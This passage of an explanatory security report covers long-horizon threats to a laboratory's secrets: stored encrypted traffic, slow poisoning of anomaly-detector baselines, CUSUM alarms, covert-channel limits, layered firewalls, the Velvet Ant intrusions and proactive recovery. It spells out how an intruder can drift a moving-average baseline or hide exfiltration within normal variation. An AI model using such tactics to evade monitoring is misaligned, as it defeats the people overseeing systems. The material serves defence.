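The NSA states as fact that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, but it names no group, victim or intercepted cable in either of its announcements. Other official texts use more tentative wording. The executive order refers to a "risk" of such collection, and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) says that foreign actors "may already be collecting" the data.

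It is plausible that states are recording encrypted traffic to decrypt with a future quantum computer, because intelligence agencies have stored encrypted messages to decrypt later in the past. In the Venona project, US codebreakers worked until 1980 on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s, helped by a Soviet mistake in preparing the keys. Volt Typhoon also steals hashed passwords and probably cracks them on its own machines, though over a much shorter time. These cases show that spies work this way, but on the public evidence, it is still only an inference from motive and ability that a state is now storing traffic for a quantum computer. Better evidence may never appear, because copying data from a cable leaves nothing for the victim to find.

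### Storage costs and stale information

A state can easily afford to store all of one laboratory's traffic, although nobody can afford to store the whole internet's. A link that averages one gigabit per second carries about 3,900 terabytes a year, and at an assumed $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $79,000. The ten-year file by itself would fit on a single disk. Another objection is that most of the stored data will be worthless by the time anyone can read it.

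Decryption is probably the tighter limit. With forward secrecy, every connection has its own temporary secrets, so the attacker has to break each one separately. Suppose the laboratory's 5,000 staff each make 100 connections a day, and a quantum computer takes an hour per connection, as in Pappalardo's estimate. One machine would need 57 years to decrypt a single day's traffic. The link between the two sites is a much easier target. If the sites agree on a new key once a day, the machine could decrypt a year of the link's traffic in about 15 days. Agreeing on a new key every minute would increase that to 60 years, although faster or additional machines would shorten it.

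Most information goes stale, as Recorded Future points out in its essay on long intrusions. An attacker who has to choose will therefore record the links most likely to carry lasting secrets, such as weapon designs, medical records or the names of informants. Staleness is a good reason not to worry much about ordinary office e-mail, but it doesn't protect the ten-year file, which the laboratory singled out because it stays valuable.

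### What to do first

The laboratory should first reduce how much data it sends and keeps. An attacker on the cable can't record data that never crosses it, so exporting only the results of analyses, as under a cap on outgoing data, also helps here. Deleting old data helps against a later intruder, but not against someone who has already recorded it.

Next, the laboratory can shorten how long the data matters. If the recorded traffic contains passwords, changing them makes that part of the recording useless. If the laboratory can publish or patent some results after six years, x falls from 10 to 6 for those results, and their encryption has to hold for 10 years instead of 14.

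The remaining systems should migrate in order of how long their data must stay secret, longest first. This requires an inventory of where the laboratory uses public-key methods, which is also the NSA's first step. Suppose the link between the sites takes six months to change and everything else takes the full four years. If the link migrates first, the old encryption must protect the last data sent under it until mid-2037, rather than the end of 2040 if the link migrates last. E-mail that must stay secret for only one year can migrate at the end of 2030 and will need protection only until the end of 2031.

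Matishak and Martin report that NSA guidance suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for equipment that can't be upgraded yet. This gives a good margin against better factoring on ordinary computers but only a small one against a quantum computer. In the most efficient method that *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* discusses, the number of logical qubits grows in proportion to key length, so a 3,072-bit key needs only about 50 percent more than a 2,048-bit key.

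Finally, the laboratory can combine old and new methods in a hybrid. The two ends run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange side by side, then mix both results into one key. An attacker has to break both exchanges to read the recording. If someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer can exploit, the elliptic-curve exchange still protects the data.

That protection ends once a large quantum computer exists, because the computer can break the elliptic curve, leaving only ML-KEM. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids built on different mathematical foundations and the highest security level that each application can support. It also recommends systems that let staff replace a method quickly. However, a replacement protects only later traffic, so the combination has to be strong enough when the laboratory sends the data.

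Because the laboratory has only two sites, staff can also carry a long random key from one to the other on a portable drive, and both sites can mix it into every key they agree on. An attacker who later broke the key exchange would still have to steal the carried key to decrypt the recording, so both sites should replace that key regularly and destroy every copy of the old one.

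## Anomaly detection when the attacker moves slowly

Copying traffic from an outside cable leaves no trace inside the laboratory. An intruder who takes the ten-year file from within has to read it and send it somewhere, which changes how much data moves. Anomaly detection looks for such changes and does not need a description of the attack in advance. The detector learns a baseline of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when new behaviour differs too much from it.

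Suppose the laboratory has no download cap and relies on an alarm instead. Staff download an average of 1,000 megabytes a day from the server that holds the secret file. The standard deviation, or typical daily variation, is 100 megabytes. The alarm sounds when a day's total is more than three standard deviations above the baseline, so the threshold starts at 1,300 megabytes.

### How an attacker can train the baseline

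Staff start new projects and finish old ones, so a baseline that never changed would eventually cause constant alarms. A common solution is a moving average. With a 30-day time constant, the baseline moves each day by one-thirtieth of the gap between that day's total and the baseline. A day with 1,150 megabytes would raise a baseline of 1,000 megabytes to 1,005.

An intruder can exploit these updates by taking slightly more data each day. If the daily total rises by r standard deviations a day, the baseline follows with a lag. Each day the baseline makes up one-thirtieth of the lag, so the lag settles at 30r, where this correction equals the daily rise. Random variation aside, the alarm never sounds if r is below 0.1, or 10 megabytes, because the lag stays below three standard deviations. After a year at that limit, the daily total would be about 4,650 megabytes, roughly 36 standard deviations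 above its starting point. The intruder would have the whole terabyte after about 450 days.

This pace is too risky for the intruder, because with a lag of almost three standard deviations, random variation would set off the alarm nearly every second day. But the intruder can go ten times more slowly, raising the total by 1 megabyte a day. The lag is then only 0.3 standard deviations, and alarms increase only from about one in two years to one in nine months. At this pace, copying the file takes just under four years.

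Even with a longer time constant, the moving average is only a delay control. With a constant of one year, an attacker can raise the measured value by up to about 0.008 standard deviations a day without triggering the alarm, which adds up to 30 standard deviations in ten years.

### The boiling-frog experiments

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this kind of attack, a form of poisoning, which means feeding a detector misleading data while it learns. The paper called it "boiling frog", after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly. The target was a detector for large networks based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, such as a daily rise and fall on many links at once. The detector treats traffic that fits these patterns as normal and raises an alarm if too much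 traffic doesn't fit.

The attacker in the experiments wants to send a flood of traffic along one route to overload a victim. Beforehand, the attacker adds junk traffic to the same route, mostly when it is already busy. The route's traffic then varies more, so PCA includes this variation among the normal patterns and the later flood no longer stands out.

The traffic records came from Abilene, a US research network, and covered 144 routes at five-minute intervals in 2004. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 percent of simulated floods. After one week of junk traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10 percent, it missed 28 percent.

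In the slow version, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, minus whatever it had flagged, and the attacker added a little more junk traffic each week. When the junk grew by 5 percent a week, the detector missed 50 percent of floods after three weeks, and with 15 percent growth it missed more than 70 percent. The detector discarded only about 5 percent of the junk when growth was 5 percent a week or less. With 15 percent growth it discarded much more at first, but after about a month it had trained on enough poisoned traffic that its rejection rate fell to the same level.

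Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on simulated traffic with the same pattern every week, because the real Abilene traffic changed too much for the detector to work reliably from one week to the next. They argue that a detector that fails under such easy conditions has a serious flaw. Their argument is reasonable, but the exact percentages may not carry over to real networks.

Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces PCA's usual measure of variation with one based on medians. The median is the middle value of a set, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. If the laboratory's totals on five days are 990, 1,000, 1,005, 1,010 and 1,600 megabytes, the mean is 1,121 but the median is 1,005. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE's model of normal traffic, and that ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector when there was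 no poisoning. However, medians protect only against data that is wrong some of the time. An intruder who adds 10 megabytes to every day's total raises the median by 10 megabytes.

### How far a detector can move

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates limits on this kind of poisoning for a simpler detector. The detector represents each item, such as a web request, as a point in space. Its baseline is the centre of n earlier points, and any new point further from the centre than a fixed radius sets off an alarm. The attacker's best strategy is to keep sending points just inside that radius, all in the same direction from the centre, so that each one moves the centre a little further that way.

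The table gives the greatest distance, in radii, that the attacker can move the centre with i points. In the examples, n is 30 and the attacker sends one point a day.

| How the detector learns | Greatest movement | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, attacker supplies all new data | i/n | 12 | 122 |
| Average of all data ever seen, attacker supplies all new data | ln(1 + i/n) | 2.6 | 4.8 |
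| Moving average, attacker supplies a share ν of new data | ν/(1 − ν) on average | At most 0.25 if ν is 20% | At most 0.25 if ν is 20% |

The first row matches the laboratory's alarm. With a radius of three standard deviations and n = 30, each day's reading can move the centre by 0.1 standard deviations.

A detector that keeps all its past data is much harder to shift, because each new point counts for less. An attacker would need nearly 16,000 years to shift it as far as the moving average can be shifted in one year. But it also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes, which Kloft and Laskov consider a decisive disadvantage in practice.

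The limit in the last row doesn't depend on time, so the attacker can't move the centre past it by continuing for longer. Each honest point pulls the centre back towards its original position, and the pull gets stronger as the centre moves further away. At a distance of ν/(1 − ν) radii, the honest points pull back as hard as the attacker's points push.

Kloft and Laskov tested this limit with ten days of web requests to a German research institute and 20 known attacks on web servers. To make the detector accept an attack, the attacker had to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the training data, depending on the attack. In simulations of an attack that theoretically needed 15.2 percent, the attacker failed with 14 percent and succeeded with 16 percent.

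On a busy website, supplying that much traffic is expensive. But the limit doesn't protect the laboratory's daily total, because the intruder can add to every reading. For the limit to apply, the laboratory would have to train its detector on individual downloads, most of them by staff whose accounts the intruder doesn't control. The limit also holds only if honest behaviour stays the same on average and the original baseline contained no attack.

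Kloft and Laskov also recommend that the detector stop learning when false alarms become too frequent, which in their tests meant more than 0.5 percent of honest requests. When an attacker drags the centre away, honest points on the other side start to fall outside the radius, so a rise in false alarms can be a sign of poisoning. Staff may instead be tempted to respond by making the detector less sensitive.

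### Newer detectors

Many detectors now use neural networks. Researchers call a change in the data these networks learn from "concept drift". *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) explains that drift is especially difficult in security because attackers respond to defenders' tracking by changing their methods, and legitimate behaviour keeps changing too. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) warns that an attacker can imitate harmless drift, but its threat model excludes drift that an attacker causes.

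Some detectors keep a store of old examples so that they can still recognize earlier attacks after learning new ones. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that such a detector treats its stored examples as reliable at every update, so one corrupted example can affect all later versions. Retraining from this store doesn't undo a patient attacker's progress, so the laboratory would have to rebuild the store from checked examples.

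Drift alarms may not detect poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a standard drift alarm on attack detectors for networks of internet-connected devices. When the attacker swapped the labels "attack" and "normal" on some training samples, none of the alarms coincided with an altered sample. When the attacker added noise to the data instead, few did, and in one test only one of 24 alarms did. This evidence is limited, because an alarm shortly after an altered sample could still be useful. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them, so testing the classifier alone doesn't show how the two perform together.

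A baseline that never updates can also miss slow changes. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained simulated walking robots and gradually corrupted their sensor readings. Each trial set a fixed baseline over 300 normal steps, then added drift for up to 700 more. The detectors almost never raised an alarm below a certain rate of drift, but almost always did slightly above it. A larger neural network made no real difference. Three types of detector also missed every drift that swung back and forth around zero.

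Hong's trials involved no attacker and were short. A steady rise that goes unnoticed for 700 steps could be obvious after 7,000 if the baseline is fixed. Drift that swings back and forth wouldn't help a data thief either, since copying can only add to the daily total.

However, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found in *Can't Boil This Frog* that continually retrained neural detectors in industrial control systems were more robust to poisoning than detectors in other fields had seemed. Rubinstein and colleagues' slow attacks lasted about 20 weeks at most, so the claim that poisoning can work over several years rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

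### Adding up small deviations

Even with a fixed baseline, an alarm that checks each day separately is poor at detecting small thefts. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations from the baseline across days. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, recommends the method for detecting small shifts and gradual drift in industrial processes. Javed and Paxson also added up small excesses in the number of failed logins across a site.

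A CUSUM for the laboratory's downloads works as follows:

1. Fix a reference for normal downloads, here 1,000 megabytes a day, and don't update it.
2. Each day, subtract the reference and a small allowance, k, from the day's total. Add the result to the running sum.
3. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h.

If k is 50 megabytes and the first four days have totals of 1,120, 980, 1,090 and 1,150, the sums for those days are 70, 0, 40 and 140. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides, explains that the best k is half the shift one wants to detect. This gives the fastest detection of that shift for a given rate of false alarms.

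An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average time to an alarm. With all quantities in standard deviations, let Δ be the actual shift minus k, and let b be h + 1.166. The average number of days is then about

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ 2Δ².

Suppose the laboratory accepts one false alarm a century and wants to detect a shift of one standard deviation, or 100 megabytes a day. Then k is 0.5. Without a theft, Δ is −0.5, and an average of 36,525 days between false alarms requires b to be about 9.8, so h is about 8.6, or 865 megabytes. With the theft, Δ is +0.5, and the formula gives an average detection time of about 18 days.

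The table compares the CUSUM with a simple daily alarm that has the same false alarm rate. Each row uses a CUSUM tuned to that size of theft.

| Extra data per day | Average time to a CUSUM alarm | Data taken by then | Average time to a daily alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes | 18 days | 1.8 gigabytes | 2.3 years |
| 10 megabytes | 850 days | 8.5 gigabytes | 65 years |
| 1 megabyte | 38 years | 14 gigabytes | 96 years |

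Even in the last row, where detection appears to fail, an intruder taking 1 megabyte a day would have less than 4 gigabytes after ten years. Copying the whole terabyte in that time would require taking about 274 megabytes a day, which the CUSUM tuned to 100 megabytes would detect within a week on average.

The same CUSUM would take about 22 years on average to detect a theft of 10 megabytes a day, so the laboratory should run several side by side, each tuned to a different size of theft, although each adds its own false alarms. The formula assumes that the days are independent, but busy days tend to follow each other during a project. The laboratory should test its alarm limits on several years of its own records before relying on these figures.

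### The square-root law

In the table, an intruder who steals 10 megabytes a day instead of 100 goes undetected about 48 times as long but takes less than five times as much data. This is close to a general rule engineers have proved for hidden radio messages.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who wants to reach a receiver, Bob, while a watcher, Willie, listens through noise and tries to tell whether she is transmitting at all. If Alice can use the channel n times, the number of bits she can hide grows only in proportion to √n. If she tries to make it grow faster, then over a long enough time either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob won't be able to read the message reliably.

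If an intruder takes the same amount of data from the laboratory every day, the total theft grows in proportion to the number of days, but the random variation in the laboratory's total downloads grows only with the square root, because high and low days partly cancel out. With a daily standard deviation of 100 megabytes, the standard deviation of the total over 100 days is 10 × 100 megabytes, or 1 gigabyte, so the intruder can hide roughly that much. Over 10,000 days it is 10 gigabytes, so taking a hundred times as long lets the intruder hide only ten times as much data.

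Over the laboratory's ten years, the amount is about 6 gigabytes, or 0.6 percent of the file. Stealing even this much would be risky for the intruder. If the laboratory set a limit on the ten-year total halfway between the normal figure and the figure expected with the theft, it would have a 69 percent chance of detecting the theft and a 31 percent chance of a false alarm.

The proof assumes that Alice and Bob share a secret in advance, and that the noise has a constant strength and follows a bell curve. To reach the full square-root rate, Alice must also know a minimum level for the noise on Willie's channel. Later work extended the law to other kinds of noise, and *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) notes that the law also appears in steganography, which hides messages in other material such as images.

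The law can fail if the watcher doesn't know the background precisely. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that Alice can then hide messages at a steady rate, so a hundred times as much time gives her a hundred times as much data. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes another exception for messages hidden in the timing of queued data, if the two sides share a long enough secret key. A detector that measures only the amount of data would miss messages hidden in its timing.

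The laboratory can only estimate its normal downloads, and an average based on one year of records will typically be wrong by about 5 megabytes a day. An intruder who hid within that error by taking 5 megabytes a day would have about 18 gigabytes after ten years. If staff habits can shift downloads by 50 megabytes a day without anyone knowing why, the hidden amount could reach 180 gigabytes over the same period. The laboratory may therefore gain more from finding out why its downloads change than from making its alarm more sensitive.

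### What to compare behaviour with

The detector should measure something the intruder can't avoid changing, such as the network traffic created by copying a file. Intruders can easily evade an alarm on logins at odd hours by keeping to working hours, as Volt Typhoon may have done.

#### A frozen reference

The simplest protection against poisoning is a frozen reference, which only a named person can change, with a written reason. The laboratory can keep its moving average to catch sudden changes and compare that average with the frozen reference every three months. In the earlier example of a 1-megabyte daily rise, the moving average would be more than three standard deviations above the frozen reference by the end of the first year.

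A frozen reference is useful only if no intruder was copying data when the laboratory recorded it. Otherwise, the reference includes the theft as normal behaviour. The laboratory should therefore rebuild the server before recording, or ask staff how much data their work requires and investigate any difference from the recorded amount.

#### Peers

A detector can also compare each account with others that do similar work. If 25 researchers start the same project, their downloads rise together, and the difference between each person's downloads and the group's median hardly changes. An intruder who controls one account can't move that median much, however slowly the theft grows.

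This comparison fails if the intruder spreads the theft over all 25 accounts, so the laboratory also needs to watch the total. It also doesn't work for machines that have no peers, such as the laboratory's only server that signs login tokens.

#### Several time windows

Comparing the same figures over different periods makes slow changes easier to see. If downloads rise by 1 megabyte a day, the second year's daily average is 365 megabytes above the first year's, whereas chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 megabytes. This comparison requires only one number per day, so the laboratory can keep ten years of totals even if it deletes the detailed logs.

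Comparing each year with the previous one can still miss a slow intruder. Suppose an intruder raises the total by 5 percent at the start of each year, staff downloads stay the same, and nobody questions the growth. In the tenth year the total would be 55 percent higher than in the first, and by the end of that year the intruder would have copied about 940 gigabytes. One comparison should therefore always go back to the first year.

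Adding training periods doesn't help if an attacker can poison the data from all of them. Kloft and Laskov discuss a defence that trains several small models on different periods and rejects data that any of them flags as abnormal. An attacker who knows the models can send data that none of them flags, and so influence the next model.

#### Fixed rules

The laboratory doesn't need a learned baseline for behaviour that should never vary. The key server should never open a connection to the internet, a retired employee's account should never log in, and the secret file should never change. One violation is enough to raise an alarm. In terms of the square-root law, these behaviours have no background variation in which an intruder could hide.

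Fixed rules work best on machines with a narrow job. The laboratory can create more such machines by splitting functions across separate servers. A server that stores the secret file and also handles staff e-mail has many legitimate reasons to contact other machines. If the laboratory moves e-mail to another server, the remaining reasons are few enough for staff to write down.

### The cost in false alarms

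A detector that doesn't adapt will raise alarms when legitimate behaviour changes. Suppose a new project adds 50 megabytes a day to the laboratory's downloads. The CUSUM tuned to a theft of 10 megabytes would sound within about four months and keep sounding until somebody changed the reference. Even a small error in the reference can make false alarms much more frequent. If normal downloads are really 1,005 megabytes a day instead of 1,000, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about every seven and a half years instead of once a century.

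Monitoring more accounts produces more false alarms. If each of the 5,000 staff accounts has an alarm at three standard deviations, checked daily, the laboratory gets about seven false alarms a day. Even one false alarm per account per century adds up to about 50 a year. To have only one a year across all accounts, each account can have only one false alarm in 5,000 years. Going from one per century to one in 5,000 years increases a CUSUM's average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 18 days to about 25, and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations from 850 days to about 1,600. The laboratory could therefore set high alarm thresholds for individual accounts and reserve its most sensitive alarms for the few servers that matter most.

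Attackers can cause false alarms deliberately. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes poisoning a spam filter with messages full of ordinary words. When such messages made up 1 percent of the training set, the filter blocked 40 percent of legitimate mail. Staff might well switch off such a filter, and a patient attacker could wait for them to switch off the laboratory's alarms too.

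The intruder can also use a planned change to hide a larger theft. If staff know that a project will start in March, the intruder can begin the theft in the same week so that staff attribute the rise in downloads to the project. The laboratory should therefore estimate the project's needs in advance and raise the reference by that amount, not by the rise the detector records. If staff expect the project to add 200 megabytes of downloads a day and the actual rise is 260, the person who approves the change still has to explain the other 60.

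## Firewalls, isolated networks and rebuilding systems

The laboratory might protect its isolated network with one firewall around the office network, a second around the servers and a third at the edge of the isolated network. How well these firewalls hold against an attacker who can wait depends mostly on whether the attacker keeps the progress made at each one.

### The arithmetic of layers

People usually claim that layers multiply an attacker's difficulty. If three independent layers each fail 1 percent of the time, each attempt has the one-in-a-million chance of success worked out earlier. At one attempt a month, an attacker would take about 83,000 years on average to succeed.

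This is correct only if the attacker has to pass all three layers in a single attempt and starts again from outside after any failure. An intruder who gets through the first firewall can leave a hidden program behind it and work on the second from there. If the intruder tries the next layer once a month, with a 1 percent chance of success each time, each layer takes 100 months on average, so all three take 300 months, or 25 years. The times add up instead of multiplying, so a fourth layer would add only about eight years. The 25 years is an average, and the chance that the intruder gets through all three layers within ten years is 12 percent.

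Rebuilding restores much of the protection that comes from multiplying the chances of breaching each layer. If the laboratory rebuilds every machine in all three layers from clean copies once a year, the attacker needs three successes within 12 tries. The chance of that is about 0.02 percent a year, so the attacker would need about 4,900 years on average.

| Time between full rebuilds | Average time until all three layers fall | Chance within ten years |
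|---|---|---|
| No rebuilds | 25 years | 12% |
| 5 years | About 220 years | 4.4% |
| 2 years | About 1,160 years | 0.9% |
| 1 year | About 4,900 years | 0.2% |
| 6 months | About 25,600 years | 0.04% |

These figures assume that each rebuild also fixes the flaw the attacker used. If the clean copy has the same flaw as the old machine, the attacker returns at once, and the average falls back to 25 years. Even if getting back through each known flaw took a month, the average would be only about 27 years. The laboratory also has to rebuild all the layers at the same time. If it rebuilds the outer firewall in March and the inner one in September, an intruder already behind the inner firewall can retake the outer one from inside.

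A flaw common to all the layers does even more damage, because the attacker needs only one success, which takes 100 months on average. The attacker then has a 70 percent chance of breaking in within ten years, and yearly rebuilding doesn't lower that chance unless somebody fixes the flaw. Even if only one in ten of the flaws an attacker might find works on all three layers, the average time to break in with yearly rebuilding drops from 4,900 years to about 80.

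Adding layers increases an attacker's risk of discovery. Suppose that in each month of trying, there is a 1 percent chance that staff discover the intruder and remove every foothold. The attacker then has about an even chance of passing one layer undiscovered, and about a one in eight chance of passing three. But this calculation assumes that somebody is watching each layer and that staff remove every foothold, and long intrusions show how hard complete removal can be.

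### Operation Highland

In June 2026 the incident-response firm Sygnia published its investigation of an intrusion it calls Operation Highland. In *AI Autopsy*, Muncaster (2026) identifies the victim only as a provider of critical infrastructure. Sygnia attributes the intrusion to Velvet Ant, a hacking group with links to China. The group targeted a part of the victim's network that had no direct internet connection, much like the laboratory's isolated network.

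Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, describes three stages of the breach. Velvet Ant first installed altered versions of public networking tools on internet-facing servers. It disguised them as ordinary system processes and set them to restart after every reboot.

Next the group used a compromised web server to reach the isolated network. The server passed certain requests to a second machine. There, a program that the group had named "uptime", after a harmless standard command, opened remote sessions into the isolated network and ran scripts there. Data could come out the same way. The isolated network didn't need its own internet connection for this to work.

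In the third stage, the group altered the programs that decide who may log in. On Linux, services pass this decision to a set of shared modules called PAM, and administrators usually connect through a program called OpenSSH. Investigators found nine malicious versions of the main PAM login module, each built in a different environment. Some accepted a secret password, and others also recorded the usernames and passwords of people who logged in. The altered OpenSSH programs also captured passwords and typed commands, and had a hidden switch that kept the group's own sessions out of the logs. The group also added its own keys to the lists of keys that servers accept.

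Changing passwords did nothing to stop this. The secret password was built into the login module, so it worked whatever passwords the staff chose. The module also recorded each new password the first time its owner used it, and the group's own keys didn't depend on passwords. According to The Hacker News, ending the intruders' open sessions didn't help either.

The figure of nearly ten years comes from logs of passwords and commands left by one older version of the altered OpenSSH programs. Investigators used these logs to trace the intrusion back to 2016. The logs show that somebody was in the network then, but they can't show that access was continuous. MITRE's *Velvet Ant* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers, dates the group's activity to at least 2021, so the link to 2016 depends on Sygnia's analysis. Even five years would be enough to defeat most of the controls in the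 laboratory's table.

A fixed rule would have worked better than a baseline of normal behaviour, because the intruders' activity looked like ordinary administration. Login modules change only when administrators install an update, so a daily comparison with the supplier's original could have exposed the alteration on the first day, if the comparison ran on a machine the intruders didn't control. The laboratory should also list every machine that can open a connection into its isolated network, then every machine that can reach one of those, and so on until the list stops growing.

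### Why the clean-up was dangerous

The administrators relied on the compromised programs for their own work. If they replaced a login module with the wrong version, or one that lacked a supporting file, they could lock themselves out of a machine that ran critical infrastructure.

The network's isolation made this worse because most of the affected machines couldn't download clean software from its suppliers. The machines also ran several kinds and versions of Linux, so each needed its own matching replacement. Mitchell reports that Sygnia built a test laboratory to rehearse the recovery, recorded each machine's exact set-up beforehand, and checked immediately after each replacement that logins worked.

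Chen Tiktin, who led Sygnia's response team, warned in an interview with Muncaster against deleting first and validating later. Tiktin recommends that organisations keep offline copies of critical systems and regularly test that they can restore them. But if the laboratory keeps backups for only one year and the intruder arrived five years ago, every backup contains the intruder's programs. The laboratory should therefore take programs from the supplier's signed originals and use its backups only for data. It also has to check settings as it restores them, since a list of accepted keys is data too and may include the intruder's.

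### How Velvet Ant survived an eviction

Sygnia's *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence* describes an earlier case in which a clean-up missed a machine. The investigation began in late 2023 at a large organisation where Velvet Ant had been present for about three years.

The first clean-up appeared to work, and the alarms Sygnia had set to detect the group's return did not go off. But the group had left hidden programs idle for months on old Windows Server 2003 machines, which had little logging and couldn't run the organisation's security software, and it resumed the attack from those machines. In a second clean-up, the defenders rebuilt dozens of machines, retired many of the old servers and blocked hundreds of addresses and files connected with the attack.

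Several days later, new infections set off the alarms. The programs on these machines had no outside address to contact and received their commands from an internal file server. Sygnia monitored that server and traced the commands to a load balancer, a device that distributes traffic among servers. A team had begun installing it for a disaster-recovery project and never finished, so nobody thought it was running, and the clean-up had left it out. It sat outside the main firewall, where the new blocks didn't apply, and checked once an hour for instructions from the group.

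Sygnia eventually removed the group, partly because alarms caught its return within days. The firm later met similar resistance elsewhere from another group. Paganini (2025), in *China-linked group Fire Ant exploits VMware and F5 flaws since early 2025*, reports that this second group kept operating through attempts to remove it and adapted as the defenders worked.

Evictions fail partly because defenders must find every foothold. If an intruder has 20 independent footholds and the defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, they have only a 36 percent chance of finding them all. With a 99 percent chance for each, they would still miss at least one 18 percent of the time. Rebuilding every machine, including those that look clean, avoids this problem as long as the list of machines is complete, but such lists tend to omit machines from unfinished projects years ago.

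### The order of an eviction

The two cases suggest a procedure for removing an intruder who has had years to settle in:

1. Map every foothold while changing as little as possible. After defenders found one foothold in the 2024 case, the group quickly moved to another, so a partial removal mostly serves as a warning.
2. Compare programs, settings and lists of accepted keys with known-good copies. This has to run from a clean machine, because a compromised one can return false results. It also finds altered versions of legitimate programs, for which no alarm may exist.
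3. Disconnect the affected machines and rebuild them together, after rehearsing on test machines. If some stay connected and unrepaired, the intruder can use them to infect the clean ones.
4. Close the entry point before reconnecting anything. Otherwise the intruder comes back through the same flaw, as in the 25-year calculation.
5. Replace all credentials, including passwords, keys and machine certificates, and only then reconnect.

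The credentials are replaced last because an altered login program would record the new ones, as The Hacker News also points out. Until step 5, however, an intruder could use the old credentials to re-enter a rebuilt machine, so the rebuilt machines must stay offline between steps 3 and 5.

The theft can continue during mapping. If the laboratory finds an intruder copying 1 gigabyte a day, the intruder could take up to 30 gigabytes of the secret file during a month of mapping. The laboratory could instead cut off access to the file at once, under a plausible pretext such as a failed disk, and keep mapping the rest of the network. Where an intruder could damage physical equipment, waiting may be too dangerous, and the owner may have to accept a less complete eviction.

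### Proactive recovery

Proactive recovery rebuilds machines on a schedule, instead of waiting for someone to discover an intruder, and does so without stopping the service. The service runs on several machines, called replicas, that each process the same requests and compare results. As long as few enough replicas are compromised at any one time, the uncompromised ones outvote them.

Let n be the number of replicas and f the largest number that may be compromised at once. The usual condition is

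n ≥ 3f + 1.

If up to f of a service's n replicas may be compromised, the service has to be able to act on n − f replies, because compromised replicas may refuse to answer. But the replicas that don't answer may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case up to f of the replies received may be false. The honest replies, at least n − 2f of them, are certain to outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than 3f. Four replicas can therefore tolerate one compromised machine, and seven can tolerate two.

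Without rebuilding, this is a poor defence against patience, because the attacker can collect replicas one at a time. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, changed the condition so that it applies only within a short window. ("Byzantine" faults are those in which a machine may behave in any way at all, including lying.) Any number of replicas can fall over the life of the system, provided that no more than f fall within one window. Each replica recovers as follows:

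1. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory, which the attacker can't alter or delay without physical access.
2. The replica restarts and agrees on new keys with the others, using a private key locked in a separate chip. The others reject messages made with the old keys, so an attacker who copied those can't impersonate it.
3. It checks its data against the other replicas and fetches whatever is missing or corrupt.
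4. The next replica takes its turn.

In experiments with a file service, Castro and Liskov achieved windows of 2 to 10 minutes with little loss of speed. An attacker can lengthen the window by flooding the network, but the replicas time each recovery and alert an administrator when it takes too long.

Suppose each of four replicas has an independent 10 percent chance per year of a break-in. Without rebuilding, the chance that an attacker compromises at least two within ten years is 87 percent. If each replica is rebuilt weekly, the chance that two are compromised at the same time during those ten years falls to about 1.3 percent, and daily rebuilding lowers it to about 0.2 percent.

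The scheme needs spare machines, because a replica that is restarting may not be able to answer. *The Bedrock of Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2022) gives 3f + 2k + 1 as the number of replicas needed to keep the service available while f are compromised and k are recovering. With one compromised and one recovering, the service needs six machines, compared with four if none were recovering. *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (2008) warns that a service can become unavailable if too many replicas recover at once, and proposes moving the work to a pool of clean standby machines in coordinated turns.

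The weak point is again the independence of the replicas. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) suggests running different operating systems or separately written programs, but the laboratory would then have to maintain four systems instead of one. Since a rebuilt replica may still have its old flaw, *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) adds that replicas must be rebuilt faster than attackers can compromise them.

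*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) combines rebuilding machines with removing crashed ones and adding new ones, to keep the number of failures at or below f. It assumes the attacker can reach the part of each machine that runs the service but not the part that controls recovery. Operation Highland is a reason to check that assumption, because the intruders there had taken over the programs administrators would have used for the repair.

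Replication keeps the service's answers correct, but it does not keep a file secret, because each replica holds a full copy of the data and a thief needs only one. The laboratory could use proactive recovery for its login service, with the signing key split into shares, but keeping four copies of the ten-year file would give an intruder four places to steal it from.

### When a reset removes only part of the intruder

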